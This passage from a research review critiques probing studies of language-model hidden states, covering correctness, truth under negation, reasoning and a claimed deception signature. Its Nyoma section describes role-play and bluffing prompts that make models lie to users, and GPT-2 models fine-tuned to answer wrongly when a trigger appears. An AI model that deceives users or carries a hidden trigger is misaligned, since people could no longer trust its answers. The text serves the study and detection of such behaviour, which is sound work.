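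The result for correctness doesn't extend to every model. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9 and 21.3 points over the best prompt baseline, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen model larger than the Llama gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's probe isn't mainly detecting refusals either, because its gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points when refusals were left out.

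Llama's probe also worked on datasets it hadn't seen. Without refitting, it kept 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common label, while the probes for Qwen and Google's Gemma 2 2B lost theirs on average. This is better evidence of a general correctness signal than a high score on one dataset, because the features that make PopQA questions easy or hard may not do so in TriviaQA.

### True statements and the word "not"

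The truth study's most useful result for this question comes from changing the statements. A true and a false statement in the same template have the same wrapper, so wrapper length can't separate them. If each country appears about equally often in true and false statements, single words shouldn't help much either, because truth then depends on which city is paired with which country.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on the final token of 1,116 such statements and tested them on 478 others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was nearly perfect from layer 4. They also tested the same probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Between layers 4 and 10, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above every true one.

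Poulis and colleagues conclude that early layers capture surface features rather than truth. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would produce the same early-layer result, because "not" reverses the truth of a statement without changing the pairing. That result would have passed controls for length, template and individual words, even though the early-layer probes weren't detecting truth. From the middle layers on, the probes handled both affirmative and negated statements well.

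The probes did less well on harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these reached an AUROC of only 0.82, and one trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on them. Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of length. But they also found that performance dropped when the list grew from two cities to three and hardly fell further with four or five. This makes length a less likely explanation, because its effect would probably have been more gradual. A longer list requires the model to count, whereas with two cities it can check whether both are in the country.

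They also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In all three, probes again transferred well among the simple statements and poorly to the harder ones.

### Padding a plain question to match a role-play

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) claims to have found a signature of deception in hidden states. The claim matters for safety because a deceptive answer can look the same from the outside as a mistaken one.

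His statistic is the residual rank. For each layer, he arranges the hidden states of all the tokens as a matrix with one row per token and computes its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Each one measures how strongly the rows extend in one independent direction. Then:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all singular values)

He averages this over the layers. A high value means eight directions capture relatively little of the prompt. Like the hallucination detector D-Score, the value tends to rise with the number of tokens. If all the singular values were equal, a 43-token prompt would score 0.81 and a 73-token prompt 0.89.

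In Nyoma's main experiments, the prompts that elicit lies are longer than the honest prompts. The lie prompts ask the model to play a fiction game in which a known fact is false and to stay in character. The honest prompts are plain questions about the same facts. To control for length, Nyoma took 20 geography facts and put copies of "Note:" in front of each honest prompt until it had as many tokens as the matching lie prompt. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

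Padding raised the average residual rank of the honest prompts from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies, so the ratio between lies and honest prompts fell from 1.489 to 1.326. With and without padding, every lie scored above its honest counterpart and the AUROC was 1. Nyoma describes the separation as unchanged and concludes that the gap is about deception, not length.

But padding did remove about a quarter of the gap, which the AUROC didn't reflect because it was already at its maximum. The filler is probably also too weak a control for residual rank. Copies of the same token tend to have similar hidden states, so they add rows to the matrix but few new directions. The role-play instruction has varied words, which would raise the residual rank more than the "Note:" filler does even if they had nothing to do with lying.

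The bigger problem is that the padded prompts are still plain questions, while the lies also have a fictional setting, an instruction to stay in character and a false claim. Any of these could raise the residual rank. The obvious control is an honest role-play with similar wording, such as a fiction game in which Paris is the capital of France. A second control could keep the false claim but ask the model to correct it. If the lies still scored higher than both, Nyoma's conclusion would be much stronger.

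A steering experiment in the same paper gives some support to the fictional setting as an explanation. Nyoma added the average difference between lies and honest answers to the hidden states of honest prompts. This did not produce a plausible false answer in any of eight cases. When the addition was strong enough to change the output, the model wrote incoherent text in the style of fiction, for example naming "Harmony" instead of Mercury. Subtracting the same difference from the hidden states of lies never restored the true answer.

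Another of his experiments has better controls. In a bluffing game, the model had to make a user believe something false and could choose its own lie. Nyoma compared these prompts with a cooperative game about the same facts, in which the model had to help a teammate. The two prompts were close in length, and the AUROC was again 1 for Qwen2.5-7B (24 facts) and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (11 facts). This makes length and the game setting much less likely explanations for the separation. However, the instructions still differ, because only the bluffing prompt contains an explicit request to mislead someone. The hidden states could reflect that request without reflecting any conflict between the lie and the model's knowledge.

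Nyoma also tested for that conflict with fine-tuned GPT-2 models. One model had learned the right answers but gave wrong ones whenever a trigger appeared, while another had learned only the wrong answers. The first model's residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high as the second's. Here too, the prompts differ, because only the first model's prompts included the trigger. Running the second model with the trigger would show how much of the difference the extra tokens cause.

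Probes trained on one kind of lie in one model family and tested on another kind in another family had an average AUROC of 0.821, which is hard to explain by the wording of a single template. But the result isn't robust to padding in every model. In a version of this test that used only the role-play prompts, padding with meaningless tokens reversed the ranking for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3, cutting the AUROC from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma leaves open whether the added length caused this or Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler.

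### A concept or a better encoding of the text

A probe on hidden states may classify more prompts correctly than the best text-only classifier, as it did in Nabi's study by 15 prompts. This could mean that the model represents something individual words don't reveal, such as whether a problem takes several steps, or simply that it encodes text better. A word-frequency classifier trained on 320 prompts can't use a word that first appears in a held-out prompt, such as "perimeter". The language model's training data contained that word many times, so the model probably gives it a hidden state similar to that of "area". A probe can then classify the prompt as mathematics without having learned anything about reasoning.

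More data could help distinguish the two explanations. The size of the gain can't, because we would expect a gain under either. Nabi had 97,477 prompts after removing duplicates but used only 400. He could train the word-frequency classifier on the rest and test it on the same 400. If its errors fell from 16 to one or two, the hidden states' advantage was mostly a larger vocabulary. If they stayed near 16, the hidden states would contain something that word frequencies can't supply, though this could still be the topic as expressed through word order or notation.

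When the label describes the text, the best evidence comes from prompts where the label changes and the obvious cues don't, or the reverse. Negation did this for truth and exposed a failure in the early layers that no text-only baseline would have revealed. Reasoning about trivia would do the same for the reasoning studies, and honest role-play would do it for the deception studies. Staying accurate on such prompts without retraining is much stronger evidence that a probe tracks the concept than beating word frequencies by a few points on the original data.

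When the label describes the model's own behaviour, a researcher can control for the question's text by comparing two models on the same questions. After the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B refused only about a third, so there must be many questions where one model refused and the other confabulated. A researcher could train a separate probe on each model's hidden states to predict Qwen's behaviour. If hidden states are useful only because they encode the question well, the probe trained on Llama's should predict Qwen's refusals about as well as the one trained on Qwen's. If the Qwen probe is clearly better, the gain must come from how Qwen processes the question, since the text is the same for both models.

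The table compares the five studies, with the confabulation study's two predictions listed separately.

| Study | Models and prompts | Statistic | Baseline or control | What remained | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saglam and colleagues | Llama and Mistral chat models; benchmark questions with and without a reasoning instruction | errors of a linear boundary | same question in both sets | perfect separation in many cases | the 15 added tokens |
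| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B; 200 reasoning and 200 recall prompts | held-out accuracy | random labels 0.4875; length 0.6475; word frequencies 0.9600 | 0.9975 | maths against trivia |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, correctness | Qwen3-1.7B; 784 factual questions | held-out accuracy | best of four prompt baselines, 80.0% | +2.4 points | question difficulty |
| The same, refusal | Qwen3-1.7B; 549 refused or confabulated answers | held-out accuracy | word frequencies, 82.0% | +7.4 points | the answer's opening words |
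| Poulis and colleagues | two Llama and two Gemma models; true and false statements | held-out AUROC and transfer | equal-length templates; negated statements | near-perfect AUROC for simple facts, with transfer to negation from the middle layers | features specific to simple statements |
| Nyoma | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct; 20 facts, each with a lie and an honest answer | residual rank | honest prompts padded to equal length | ratio 1.326, down from 1.489; AUROC 1 | role-play against plain questions |
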